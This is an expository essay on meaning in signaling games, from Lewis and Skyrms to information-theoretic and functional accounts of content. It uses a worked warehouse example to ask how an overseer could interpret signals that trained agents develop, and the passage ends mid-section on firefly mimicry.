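# What it means to understand a signal in learned signaling games

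## Signaling games, trained agents and the overseer's question

A signaling game is a simple mathematical model of communication between two agents. One agent, the sender, sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act that affects both. No signal has a meaning at the outset. Philosophers, biologists and economists use the model to study how a code can arise among creatures that never agreed on one. Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have also used it to study the codes that neural networks develop when they have to cooperate.

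Nobody designs the codes that trained agents develop in signaling games, or writes a dictionary for them. A person supervising such agents will want to know what a given signal means, but it is hard to say what would count as knowing it. This is true even in a game with three states and two signals, where every number is visible.

### The game and its equilibria

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave the game its standard form. It has a set of states, a set of signals and a set of acts. Each state s has a prior probability π(s), the chance that it comes up before anyone has sent anything. The payoff u(s, a) is what the agents receive when the receiver does act a in state s. Lewis assumed common interest: sender and receiver get the same payoff for every combination of state and act, so one function u serves for both. The sender's rule σ assigns a signal to each state,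 the receiver's rule ρ assigns an act to each signal, and the two rules together make up a protocol. Applied in turn, they lead from state s to the act ρ(σ(s)). The protocol's average payoff, summed over all states, is therefore

U(σ, ρ) = Σ π(s) · u(s, ρ(σ(s))).

The payoff does not depend directly on the signal. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone describe signals in these games as arbitrary actions with no effects that anyone prefers for their own sake. Signals gain value only by helping the receiver act better than it could have without them.

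Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, works through the smallest interesting case. There are two equally likely states, two signals (call them A and B) and two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 in state 2; the right act pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. Each side has four possible rules, which gives sixteen protocols with these average payoffs:

| Sender's rule | Act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
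|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of rules such that neither side gains by changing its own rule alone. In the table, a change to the sender's rule is a move up or down a column, and a change to the receiver's rule is a move along a row. The two cells with a payoff of 1 are strict equilibria, because either side would lower the payoff by changing its rule alone. Lewis called such a pair of rules a signaling system, in which each state gets its own signal and each signal brings about the best act. Swapping A and B throughout turns one signaling system into the other with the same payoff, so nothing in the game favours either of them.

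The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria. In these cells the sender pools, sending the same signal in both states, and the receiver does the same act whatever signal it sees. The sender has no reason to vary a signal that the receiver ignores, and the receiver has no reason to attend to a signal that never varies. These equilibria are not strict, because a player's payoff stays the same if it alone changes strategy. Huttegger proves that in any game of this type, with as many signals and acts as states and one right act per state, the strict equilibria are exactly the signaling systems.

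Partial pooling, where the sender merges some states and separates others, requires at least three states if the rules involve no chance. In one example, there are three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and picks at random between signals 2 and 3 in state 3. The receiver does act 3 on signals 2 and 3, and guesses between acts 1 and 2 on signal 1. They succeed two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third under complete pooling. Signals 2 and 3 both indicate state 3, so one of them is spare, but neither player can use it to raise the success rate by changing strategy alone.

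### Convention without agreement

Lewis built the game to answer a doubt about meaning. The logical positivists had held that logical truths are true by convention, in that they follow from what people decide words mean. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that nobody had explained how there could be conventions of meaning. People usually set up a convention by agreeing on it, which requires a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's version of the difficulty, in which a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" would have to meet and agree to call a cow a cow.

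Lewis defines a convention as a kind of regularity in how people behave in some recurring situation, and they don't have to meet to establish it. Everyone must follow the regularity and expect the others to follow it, and their preferences over the possible outcomes must roughly agree. Everyone must prefer that all conform, provided that nearly all do. There must also be a rival regularity that everyone would have preferred to follow had nearly everyone else followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are arbitrary because of the rival regularity. As Quine wrote in his foreword to Lewis's book, "the syllable 'big' could have meant 'small' for all we care".

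In Lewis's example from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the belfry if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the defence accordingly. The opposite code would have worked equally well. As Lepore and Stone read him, Lewis holds that the meaning of such a signal consists only of the agents' expectations about when the sender will use it and how the receiver will respond.

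Lewis explained how the expectations could start without talk by appealing to salience, the way one option stands out from the rest, and to precedent. People try what occurs to them, and they can repeat what works. For example, someone who has found a patch of quicksand might warn others by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger reports two objections by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. First, common knowledge is a very demanding condition, and it is unclear whether people could meet it without already understanding one another. Second, no signaling system stands out in a perfectly symmetric game. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only on a passer-by who already takes it to represent a person, which is part of what needed explaining.

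Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden defended Lewis by arguing that he derives common knowledge from shared background information and shared habits of inference. Huttegger responds by asking where the reasons to believe in these come from. The dispute is still open. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, while *New solutions old problems* contends that Lewis never explained how anyone could join a linguistic convention without already having a language. The objections are stronger for trained agents than for people, because a network at the start of its training has no expectations about its partner from which an explanation could begin.

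### Learning to signal

Skyrms responded in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) by keeping Lewis's game but replacing rational choice with natural selection. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that any process that retains successful behaviour and discards unsuccessful behaviour can fill the same role. They list trial-and-error learning and the imitation of successful neighbours alongside evolution and rational choice. In all of these processes, the sender's rule and the receiver's rule each develop as they do partly because of the other.

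Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, models evolution with the replicator dynamics. Let x be the share of a large population that follows some strategy, f what its followers earn on average, and F what everyone earns on average. The share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x · (f − F).

Strategies that do better than average become more common. In the game with two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up in one of the two signaling systems. Which one depends on small chance differences in the starting mix of strategies, which is how a symmetric game produces an asymmetric outcome.

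The result is less general than Skyrms first thought. If state 1 comes up 90% of the time, a population whose receivers always do act 1 earns 0.9 without communicating. A few newcomers who respond to signals will earn only 0.5 against senders whose signals are random, so they die out before they can find each other. If the two states are equally likely, the original population also earns 0.5, and the newcomers can survive. In the game with three states, three signals and three acts, 4.7% of Kevin Zollman's simulation runs ended in partial pooling. A little random mutation seems to fix this, and high stakes can make up for a state's rarity, since predators may seldom appear but ignoring an alarm is very dangerous. Even so, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms withdrew his earlier claim that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty".

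A single pair of agents can learn with an even simpler mechanism. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyse a scheme that uses urns and balls. The sender has one urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. A fair coin flip determines the state. The sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and does the act marked on it. Each agent puts its ball back and, only if the act was right, adds another of the same kind to the same urn.

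Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender happens to draw A and the receiver happens to draw act 2. They succeed, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 2 and one for act 1. When state 2 next comes up, the chance of success is 11/18, up from 1/2. The sender's urn for state 1 is unchanged, but a draw of A there now succeeds only one time in three, because the receiver's urn for A favours act 2. A draw of B still succeeds one time in two. B is therefore more likely than A to be reinforced in state 1, although no round with B has yet taken place. The first success has tilted the system towards the code that uses A for state 2 and B for state 1.

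Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, learning converges to one of the two signaling systems, each equally likely, and the share of successful rounds approaches 100%. Pooling is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable and the process moves away from it. The guarantee is weaker with more states and signals. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, show that payoffs still rise on average and converge, but learning can end with synonyms (several signals for one state) or bottlenecks (one signal for several states).

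### Neural agents

In machine-learning experiments, the agents that play this game are neural networks. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes a typical setup. The sender takes in a list of numbers describing an object and puts out a sequence of symbols. The receiver, a second network, takes in that sequence and several candidate objects, including the one the sender saw, and picks one. Both get a reward if the pick is right, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numerical weights inside both networks to make reward more likely. Because symbols are discrete, the procedure cannot work back smoothly from the receiver's choice to the sender's weights, so the sender usually needs an extra technique, for instance one that makes signals more probable after they have led to reward.

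Networks differ from urns in two ways that matter to an observer. First, each of the sender's urns serves only one state, so adding a ball to the urn for state 2 doesn't change how the sender signals in state 1. A network uses the same weights for every input, so what it learns from one object changes what it does with others, and its rule extends to objects it has never seen in training in ways that nobody chose. Second, an observer can find the probability of each signal by counting the balls in an urn, but nobody can read a network's rule off its weights in that way. The observer has to run the network on many inputs and record the outputs.

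In 2018, Angeliki Lazaridou and her colleagues trained agents directly on the pixels of images. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) reports that the resulting protocols had some systematic structure, but that the agents tended towards makeshift vocabularies fitted to the particular game.

### The warehouse game

A made-up case small enough to calculate by hand will be useful from here on. A camera agent watches an aisle in a warehouse. A cart waits around the corner, where it cannot see the aisle. The aisle is clear half the time, has a spill on the floor a quarter of the time, and has a person in it a quarter of the time. The camera agent can send one of two signals, m1 or m2, and the cart can go or stop. Both agents receive the same payoff:

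| Act | Clear (1/2) | Spill (1/4) | Person (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose training has produced a protocol in which the camera agent sends m1 when the aisle is clear and m2 when there is a spill or a person. The cart goes on m1 and stops on m2. The average payoff is 1/2 · 4 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 4 = 3.25.

This is a strict equilibrium because any change by one side alone lowers the average payoff. After m1 the aisle is certainly clear, so the receiver, the cart, gets 4 for going and 0 for stopping. After m2 a spill and a person are equally likely, so going yields (0 − 8)/2 = −4 on average and stopping yields (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The cart therefore does best to go on m1 and stop on m2. If the cart follows that rule, the sender does worse by deviating. Sending m2 when the aisle is clear makes the cart stop, which lowers the payoff from 4 to 0. Sending m1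 when there is a spill or a person makes the cart go, which lowers the payoff from 1 to 0 for a spill and from 4 to −8 for a person.

No protocol could achieve a higher payoff, because the cart does the right act in all three states. Yet this protocol is not a signaling system, since two states share a signal. With a third signal, the camera agent could separate spills from people, but the cart would still stop for both and the payoff would stay at 3.25. Training on these payoffs therefore does not reward the finer distinction. Skyrms discusses a similar game with three states, two signals and two acts, in which the best protocol groups the middle state with one neighbour or the other, depending on which act has the higher payoff in that state.

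Other groupings do worse. If the sender used m1 for both clear and spill, the cart would still go after m1, and the sender could gain by switching to m2 for spills, so that protocol is not an equilibrium. Using m1 for both clear and person does lead to an equilibrium. After m1 there would be a person one time in three, so the cart would do better to stop. It would also stop after m2, which the sender would use only for spills. The pair earns 1.25, the same as with no signals, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, m2 identifies spills perfectly but doesn't change what the cart does.

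### What does m2 mean?

In the good protocol, the sender uses m2 whenever there is a spill or a person and at no other time, which suggests that m2 means "spill or person". This reading will fit every round as long as the agents follow their rules.

But the two states do not contribute equally to the signal's value. Stopping on m2 rather than going gains 1 point when there is a spill and 12 when there is a person. The two are equally likely, so people account for twelve thirteenths of what the agents gain by stopping. Perhaps m2 is a warning about people that also goes off for spills. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, allows for this kind of reading: a signal may barely change the probability of a state and still have a special connection with it, if that connection explains why sender and receiver keep their habits. The argument is not decisive here, because the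 cart would still gain 1 point by stopping on m2 if there were never people in the warehouse.

The third candidate is "stop". The cart stops when it receives m2, whether a spill or a person caused the signal. Lepore and Stone see a general weakness in Lewis's approach here, because a signal that indicates a fact and thereby prompts an act means both equally. A single lantern in the belfry could be a report of an attack by land, an order for the land defences, or both. The same doubt applies to m1, which could mean "clear" or "go".

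This is a problem for the overseer, a person who watches the signals from outside the game and has to judge what is going on, though not for the agents. The natural tool for an overseer is a decoding table, which pairs each signal with a gloss in a language the overseer already speaks. Someone with complete logs of the warehouse could compile one in an afternoon. The logs would show that m2 comes up in half of all rounds, that half of those rounds involve a spill and half a person, and that the cart stops every time. But the overseer would still have to choose a gloss for m2, and the choice has consequences. If the table says "person", the overseer will send help to an empty aisle half the time m2 comes up. If it says "spill or person", the overseer will never be wrong about the aisle but won't know whether anyone is in it. If it says "stop", the overseer can predict what the cart will do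 but will learn nothing about the aisle from the table.

Zubek and colleagues would be wary of the decoding table itself. They complain that most models of emergent communication treat meaning as a mapping between symbols and things, an assumption that does not hold for natural languages, which are ambiguous and include abstract talk. The complaint is relevant even in a game this small, where the sender's rule is itself a mapping. That rule maps states to signals, and turning it into a table that maps signals to English requires an account of meaning.

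The name "theory of meaning" covers two kinds of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares them to two tasks for an anthropologist who studies table manners. One is to describe a community's manners, and the other is to explain which facts about a community make those manners its own. A decoding table belongs with the first task because it assigns contents to signals. The dispute over m2 belongs with the second because the parties agree on all the probabilities, payoffs and rules but disagree about which of these facts give a signal its content.

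Philosophers disagree about how understanding a signal relates to what makes the signal mean what it does. Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, describes an influential school that treats questions about meaning as fundamentally questions about understanding. Its opponents first explain meaning in other terms, such as truth or inference, and then explain understanding as correctly recovering that meaning. The warehouse is awkward for the first school because possibly no one in it understands m2. The camera agent and the cart each have a rule, and the equilibrium requires nothing more of them. If meaning depends on understanding, it is hard to say whose understanding that would be, unless it is the overseer's. The second school can allow that m2 has a meaning that no one in the game grasps and that the overseer has to recover. That leaves open how much the overseer must recover.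 Someone with the right gloss for m2 might not know what the camera agent would send for a fallen pallet, which never appeared in training, or what the cart would do on m2 if it could also reverse.

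## Content as change in probability

On one family of accounts, a signal's content is nothing more than how it changes probabilities. Smoke raises the probability of fire whether or not anybody notices it, and m2 raises the probability that a person is in the aisle whether or not the cart has a concept of people. If these accounts are right, signals could have meanings that no one in the warehouse grasps.

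### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a strict version of the idea. A signal carries the information that something is true if, given what the receiver already knows about the possibilities, the probability that it is true is 1 with the signal and less than 1 without it.

m2 passes this test for "there is a spill or a person in the aisle", because it raises the probability from 1/2 to 1. It fails for "there is a person in the aisle", because it raises that probability only from 1/4 to 1/2. Background knowledge can change the verdict. For an overseer whose floor sensor has already excluded a spill, m2 does carry the information that there is a person.

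Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could make each of two facts 0.91 probable but their conjunction less than 0.9 probable, so it would carry each piece of information but not both together. At that threshold, information could also be lost in transmission. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may still leave A below 0.9. Finally, people ought to be able to know things from information. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and any other threshold below 1 would be just as arbitrary.

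Many philosophers think it is too demanding to require that a signal make what it indicates certain, because one event rarely makes another certain. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake, and Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, lists several later critics who agree. Dretske defended it by arguing that some possibilities, such as a demon pressing the doorbell, are too remote to count. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, replies that children ringing the bell and running away is not a remote possibility, so a ring does not make it certain that there is a visitor.

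The same problem arises in the warehouse. Suppose glare makes the camera agent send m2 for 2% of clear aisles. The aisle would still contain a spill or a person 98% of the time the agent sent m2, but by Dretske's condition m2 would carry no information about the aisle.

### The content vector

Skyrms keeps the probabilities and drops the demand for certainty. A signal has informational content if it changes the probability of at least one state, and its content is the complete list of changes. For a signal m and states s1, s2 and so on, the list (or vector) is

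⟨log2 [P(s1 | m) / P(s1)], log2 [P(s2 | m) / P(s2)], …⟩.

An entry of 1 means that the state is twice as probable given the signal as it was before, −1 means half as probable, and 0 means no change. If the signal excludes a state altogether, the entry is minus infinity. Signals also carry information about what the receiver will do, and the same formula applies with acts in place of states. In the good protocol the cart goes in half of all rounds and stops in the other half, which gives these figures:

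| | Clear | Spill | Person | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any signal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability given m2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Content of m2 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | −∞ | 1 |
| Probability given m1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Content of m1 | 1 | −∞ | −∞ | 1 | −∞ |

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, explains how Skyrms derives propositional content, the kind that fits in a that-clause, from the vector by removing every state whose entry is minus infinity and joining the rest with "or". The content of m2 about the aisle is then that there is a spill or a person, and that of m1 is that the aisle is clear. Skyrms treats propositional content as a special case because a proposition only separates the possibilities a signal excludes from those it leaves open. The vector also records how much the probability of each open possibility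 has changed, which it can do even when the signal excludes nothing.

A small change in probability can remove propositional content of this kind. If there is glare in 2% of clear aisles, the vector of m2 for clear, spill and person becomes (−4.67, 0.97, 0.97). The values for spill and person barely change, but m2 no longer excludes any state, so it has no propositional content. A trained network that samples its signals will seldom give any signal a probability of exactly zero, so its signals will usually lack propositional content too. The definition also makes false content impossible, as Birch points out, because a signal never occurs in a state that it excludes.

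The quantity of information in a signal is the average of its entries, weighted by the probabilities of the states given the signal. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after the signal and those before it. For m2 it is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1 bit, since the excluded state has no weight. For m1 it is also 1 bit. Averaging over the signals, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the mutual information of the protocol, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

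I(S; M) = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1 bit.

The state of the aisle has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The missing half bit would distinguish a spill from a person, which would take one more yes-or-no answer in half of all rounds.

Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is and has no use for changes in probability. Suppose that on the night shift the aisle has a spill in 25% of rounds, a person in 1% and nothing in 74%, and that the agents keep their rules. The vector of m2 is now (−∞, 1.94, 1.94), with equal entries for spill and person, although a spill is 25 times as likely as a person given m2. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) therefore lists the probabilities after the signal instead, which are (0, 1/2, 1/2) by day and (0, 0.96, 0.04) by night. Scarantino keeps both lists, because evidence can make a hypothesis more probable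 without making it probable. An overseer who knows how common each state is can work out either list from the other.

Content about acts helps with the dispute over "stop", because m2 can mean both "spill or person" about the aisle and "stop" about the cart, and we don't have to choose between them. Godfrey-Smith doubts that it makes sense to inform a receiver about the probabilities of its own acts, and would rather treat such a signal as an instruction. But an overseer is not the one acting, and can use a forecast of what the cart will do.

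### Reading content off the logs

All of this appeals to an overseer because it requires only counting. Skyrms identifies the probabilities with frequencies, so a log of states, signals and acts is enough to estimate every entry. No one has to decide what the camera agent believes or wants. Dretske held that information existed before minds did and was the raw material from which minds developed. Skyrms agrees, saying that "the information is just there," a remark Artiga quotes in *Models, Information and Meaning*.

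Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that the vector should count as a real theory of meaning because it assigns each signal a definite object that captures everything the signal conveys. Isaac points to Alan Turing's codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who used much of the same mathematics to infer the messages behind strings they could not read. The warehouse overseer has an easier job because the log records the states alongside the signals.

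However, the overseer can never establish from logs that an entry is minus infinity. If m2 has come up 300 times and the aisle was never clear, the true rate of clear aisles given m2 could still be 1%, which would make the entry about −5.6. The overseer's counts therefore can't show that m2 means "spill or person".

Isaac's account also requires stable probabilities, but agents change their rules during training. Suppose the camera agent used m1 for hazards and m2 for clear aisles in the first half of a log, then the reverse in the second half. Within each half, the signals perfectly distinguish hazards from clear aisles. In the combined log, m2 changes none of the probabilities, so its vector is (0, 0, 0).

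### The worst act in every state

If the cart had learned the opposite rule, going on m2 and stopping on m1, it would do the worse of its two acts in every state, and the average payoff would be 1/4 · (−8) = −2 instead of 3.25. Yet m2 would still have the vector (−∞, 1, 1) for the aisle, and the protocol would still carry 1 bit. Shea and colleagues use a general example of this kind to point out that informational content about states depends only on how common the states are and on the sender's rule, not on the receiver.

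The vector for acts changes, because m2 now makes the cart certain to go. But the quantity of information about acts is still 1 bit, so we can't detect the problem from that figure either. A signal that carries more information also isn't necessarily more useful. In the bad equilibrium described earlier, m2 occurs only for spills and the cart always stops. There, m2 carries 2 bits about the aisle, twice as much as in the good protocol, but the pair earns no more than it would with no signals.

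Skyrms saw this difficulty and granted that it seems natural to say that the information in such a case has not been successfully transmitted. He thinks we can say this without appealing to what the sender intended or what the receiver took the signal to mean. When the two have common interest, he counts information about the state as perfectly transmitted if the receiver acts as it would have if it had seen the state itself. The reversed cart fails this test, because a cart that saw a person would stop.

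The test works, but it relies on payoffs, which the vector does not include. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds it surprising that Skyrms's measures use the probabilities of the states and the two agents' rules but leave out their payoffs. Shea and colleagues do not see this omission as a fault. They regard informational content as one useful notion among others and would use a second to cover success.

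An overseer who only wants to know what is in the aisle can use m2 equally well in both warehouses, because the camera agent is just as reliable in each. But an overseer who has to judge whether the system works also needs to know about the reversed cart, which m2's content about the aisle does not reveal.

The account also applies to many things that aren't signals. A spill raises the probability of m2 from 1/2 to 1, so it carries 1 bit of information about m2, the same amount that m2 carries about a spill, but nobody would say that a spill means m2. In *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, Mann (2023) accepts that measures of correlation alone cannot distinguish signals from other correlated events. Mann replies that communication theory includes more than these measures, because its models also specify which part has the job of sending and which has the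 job of receiving.

### Dividing the world into states

The figures so far assume that the aisle has exactly three states. Birch asks what justifies a choice like this and calls the difficulty the partition problem. It shows up in the warehouse as soon as someone describes the same log in different terms:

| States distinguished | Content of m2 | In words | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, spill, person | (−∞, 1, 1) | Spill or person | 1 bit |
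| Clear, not clear | (−∞, 1) | Not clear | 1 bit |
| Person, no person | (1, −0.58) | No propositional content | 0.31 bits |

Under the second description, each state has its own signal, so a protocol that seemed to merge two states counts as a signaling system. Under the third, m2 raises the probability of a person but rules out no state.

Artiga separates the question of how many states to include from the question of what each state stands for. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, and a model of the calls might have one state for eagles and one for leopards. The same model would fit equally well if the states stood for feathers and spotted fur. Likewise, if every spill in the warehouse log was shiny and nothing else was, we cannot tell from the log whether m2 is about spills or shiny patches.

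Artiga then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that meaning is just information. Either the modeller chooses the states or some objective criterion selects them. If the modeller chooses them, a signal's meaning depends on the modeller's interests, but a monkey's call presumably meant what it does before anyone modelled it. The explanation would also be circular, because the modeller's interests and decisions themselves have content. If an objective criterion selects eagles over feathers, it must already explain most of what a theory of meaning has to explain, so the information measure presupposes such a theory and cannot supply one.

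Skyrms accepts the first option, at least in part. In a footnote that Artiga quotes, he says that the vector gives content within a particular game, and that choosing which game best fits a real situation is a modelling decision. This is more plausible for trained agents than for monkeys, because someone wrote down the states and payoffs used in training. But "spill" may be only the designer's word for what the camera agent receives as an array of pixels.

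Birch suggests an objective criterion: treat two conditions as the same state if they yield the same payoffs whatever the receiver does. This works well in the warehouse, where it separates spills from people, because the payoffs differ, and would merge employees with visitors. Birch concedes that payoffs in nature vary with very small differences in circumstances, so the criterion could yield far too many states. It also faces the second half of Artiga's dilemma. If payoffs determine which states a signal can be about, they help determine its content, and the theory is no longer purely about information.

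Artiga concludes that information in a model can help researchers track meaning without being the same thing as meaning. Similarly, the economist Bill Phillips built a machine that modelled the British economy with water running between tanks. The water was a good guide to the movement of money, even though the two are different things.

The dilemma is a weaker objection to the overseer's use of these measures. An overseer who wants to know whether anyone is in the aisle has a reason to choose the third row of the table, and after that choice the entries are as objective as any other count. The argument shows that probabilities alone don't give m2 one meaning, but a person with a definite question can still learn from m2.

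### Understanding as having the right probabilities

If content is change in probability, an overseer understands m2 by having the right conditional probabilities. Given m2, these are 0 for a clear aisle, 1/2 each for a spill and a person, and 1 for the cart stopping. Understanding comes in degrees, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how far an overseer falls short. If an overseer thinks m2 indicates a person 90% of the time and a spill 10% of the time, the divergence from the true probabilities is 0.74 bits. If the overseer reads m2 as "person" and gives a spill no chance, the divergence is infinite.

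The probability of each state given a signal may differ between shifts. An overseer who had memorised the daytime probabilities would expect to find a person half the times m2 came up on the night shift, but would find one only once in 26 times. The camera agent follows the same rule at night, so it is safer to know how often the agent sends each signal in each state. The overseer can combine that rule with the frequencies of the states on any shift to work out the probabilities given each signal.

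A fallen pallet is harder because the log contains none to count. The overseer could show the camera agent pictures of fallen pallets and record how often it sends m2. But to work out how likely a fallen pallet is when the agent sends m2, the overseer would still need to know how often pallets fall.

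## False signals and content fixed by function

If glare makes the camera agent send m2 when the aisle is clear, most people would call that a false alarm. An overseer can't justify that judgment from conditional probabilities. They reflect how often m2 coincides with a clear aisle, but they count a round with glare like any other round, not as an error.

### The problem of error

If a signal's content depends only on what it correlates with, it is hard to explain how the signal can be false. Philosophers call this the problem of error. Birch illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. The call correlates with cheetahs in much the same way as with leopards, so the correlations support only the reading "leopard or cheetah", which is true in both cases. They don't support the more natural reading, that the call means there is a leopard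 nearby and the monkey is wrong.

Birch proves that Skyrms's account rules out false propositional content. For a signal m to be false in a state s, its content must exclude s, so P(s | m) must be 0. But the sender must also send m in s at least once, which makes P(s | m) greater than 0. These requirements contradict each other for every m and s.

False signals would be possible if a state counted as excluded once its probability fell below, say, 5%. With glare in 2% of clear aisles, m2 would then exclude "clear" and could be false. Birch rejects this approach for the reasons that led Dretske to insist on certainty. Another response is to accept that these signals mean things only in the way that smoke means fire, which leaves no room for falsehood. Skyrms ruled this out by declaring that "all meaning is natural meaning", so on his view even meaning that can be false has to come from nature.

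In the 1970s the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed that a representation's content depends on what it would indicate under good conditions, regardless of what it actually indicates. Others hold that content depends on what a signal has the function of indicating, which makes a false signal a kind of malfunction. Birch finds this plausible for perception but not for communication, because an animal that tricks a rival may be functioning properly. Isaac suggests explaining false signals instead through violations of ergodicity, the assumption in information theory that the frequencies in one long sequence are representative of its source.

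### Content at a better equilibrium

Birch develops Stampe's idea with game theory. A separating equilibrium is one in which states and signals match one to one. Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content is whatever it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the agents' actual behaviour. If the agents are already at a separating equilibrium, that one is the nearest. If the game has one that they have not reached, the nearest is roughly the one that requires the smallest change in their strategies. If the game has none, the nearest is the one that the smallest change to the game itself would create, for instance a change to the cost of a signal.

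A signal can now have false content without contradiction, because it can exclude a state at the nearby equilibrium even though senders actually use it in that state some of the time.

The example is a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith named after Philip Sidney, a poet who is said to have given his water to another soldier while he himself lay dying. A sender is either healthy or needy and can signal at a cost c. A donor, related to the sender by a degree r, can give water at a cost d. The water is worth a to a needy sender and a smaller amount, b, to a healthy one. In a hybrid equilibrium, needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do, while the donor sometimes gives water after a signal and never gives it without one.

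This equilibrium requires b > c + rd. The usual separating equilibrium, where only needy senders signal, requires a ≥ c + rd ≥ b, so no game has both equilibria. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0.5 and rd is 0.2. A signal cost c of 0.2 is too low to keep healthy senders honest, but raising it to 0.3 satisfies the condition for separation. In the separating equilibrium the signal excludes "healthy", so in the original game it means "needy" and is false whenever a healthy sender uses it.

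Birch admits that sometimes no separating equilibrium is clearly the nearest. In one example, there are 100 states but only 99 signals, so the last two states share a signal. Adding a signal would give each state its own, but nothing determines which of the two would keep the old one. The warehouse has the same structure on a smaller scale. With a third signal, m2 could come to mean "person" or "spill", and neither outcome is nearer. Birch thinks it would be too strict to conclude that such a signal has no content. We could instead merge spills and people into one state, so that m2 means "not clear" and is false in glare. But we would need a reason to merge them, and the criterion Birch suggests is sameness of payoffs, which spills and people don't meet.

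### Content from what keeps a signal in use

Shea and colleagues look at why sender and receiver keep using a signal as they do. The signal's functional content consists of the states that, when they obtain, explain why this use persists. When a vervet gives the snake call, others run for the trees. Running has been useful when there were snakes, so the call means "snake" even if most calls are false alarms. A false signal need not be a malfunction, since a sender can exploit a habit that persists because of other occasions.

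Two conditions must hold before a signal has any functional content. The agents must be at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and the receiver must respond to the signal differently from at least one other. The calculation then starts from a baseline, which is what each agent would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and always did the single act that was best for it overall. For each state s in which the sender uses the signal m, let g(s) be the amount by which an agent's payoff exceeds its baseline. If the two agents' amounts differ, g(s) is the smaller one. If either agent fails to beat its baseline, s counts for nothing. Otherwise its weight is

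x(s) = P(s | m) · g(s).

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives a list that adds up to 1. The entries measure how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use; they are not probabilities. If the receiver responds to m with a mixture of acts, the calculation averages over them.

Shea and colleagues apply this to a mating display. Males are of high or low quality. Mating gives the male a payoff of 2, and gives the female 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is of low quality. If she refuses, each gets 1. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. If a quarter of males are of high quality, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which all high-quality males display, a third of low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display and none of the others.

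Half of the displays come from low-quality males, so the display excludes nothing and has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. Its functional content depends on the female's baseline payoff, which is 1 because without signals she does best to refuse everyone. Accepting half of displaying males gives her 1.5 on average when the male is of high quality and 0.5 when he isn't. Both sides do better than their baselines only when the male is of high quality, so the display means "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male performs it. Birch's rule gives the display the same content. If displaying lowered a low-quality male's payoff by more than the 1 point he can gain by mating, only high-quality males would display.

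In the warehouse, functional content distinguishes the good protocol from the one where the cart reverses its rule. The reversed cart never earns more than the baseline, so neither signal has functional content. The signals also have no functional content in the bad equilibrium, where m2 identifies spills perfectly but the cart always stops.

### Contexts of common interest

Fireflies illustrate the problem of error. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. If the flash meant whatever it was correlated with, it would mean "receptive *Photinus* female or hungry *Photuris*", and it would be true even when a predator sent it.

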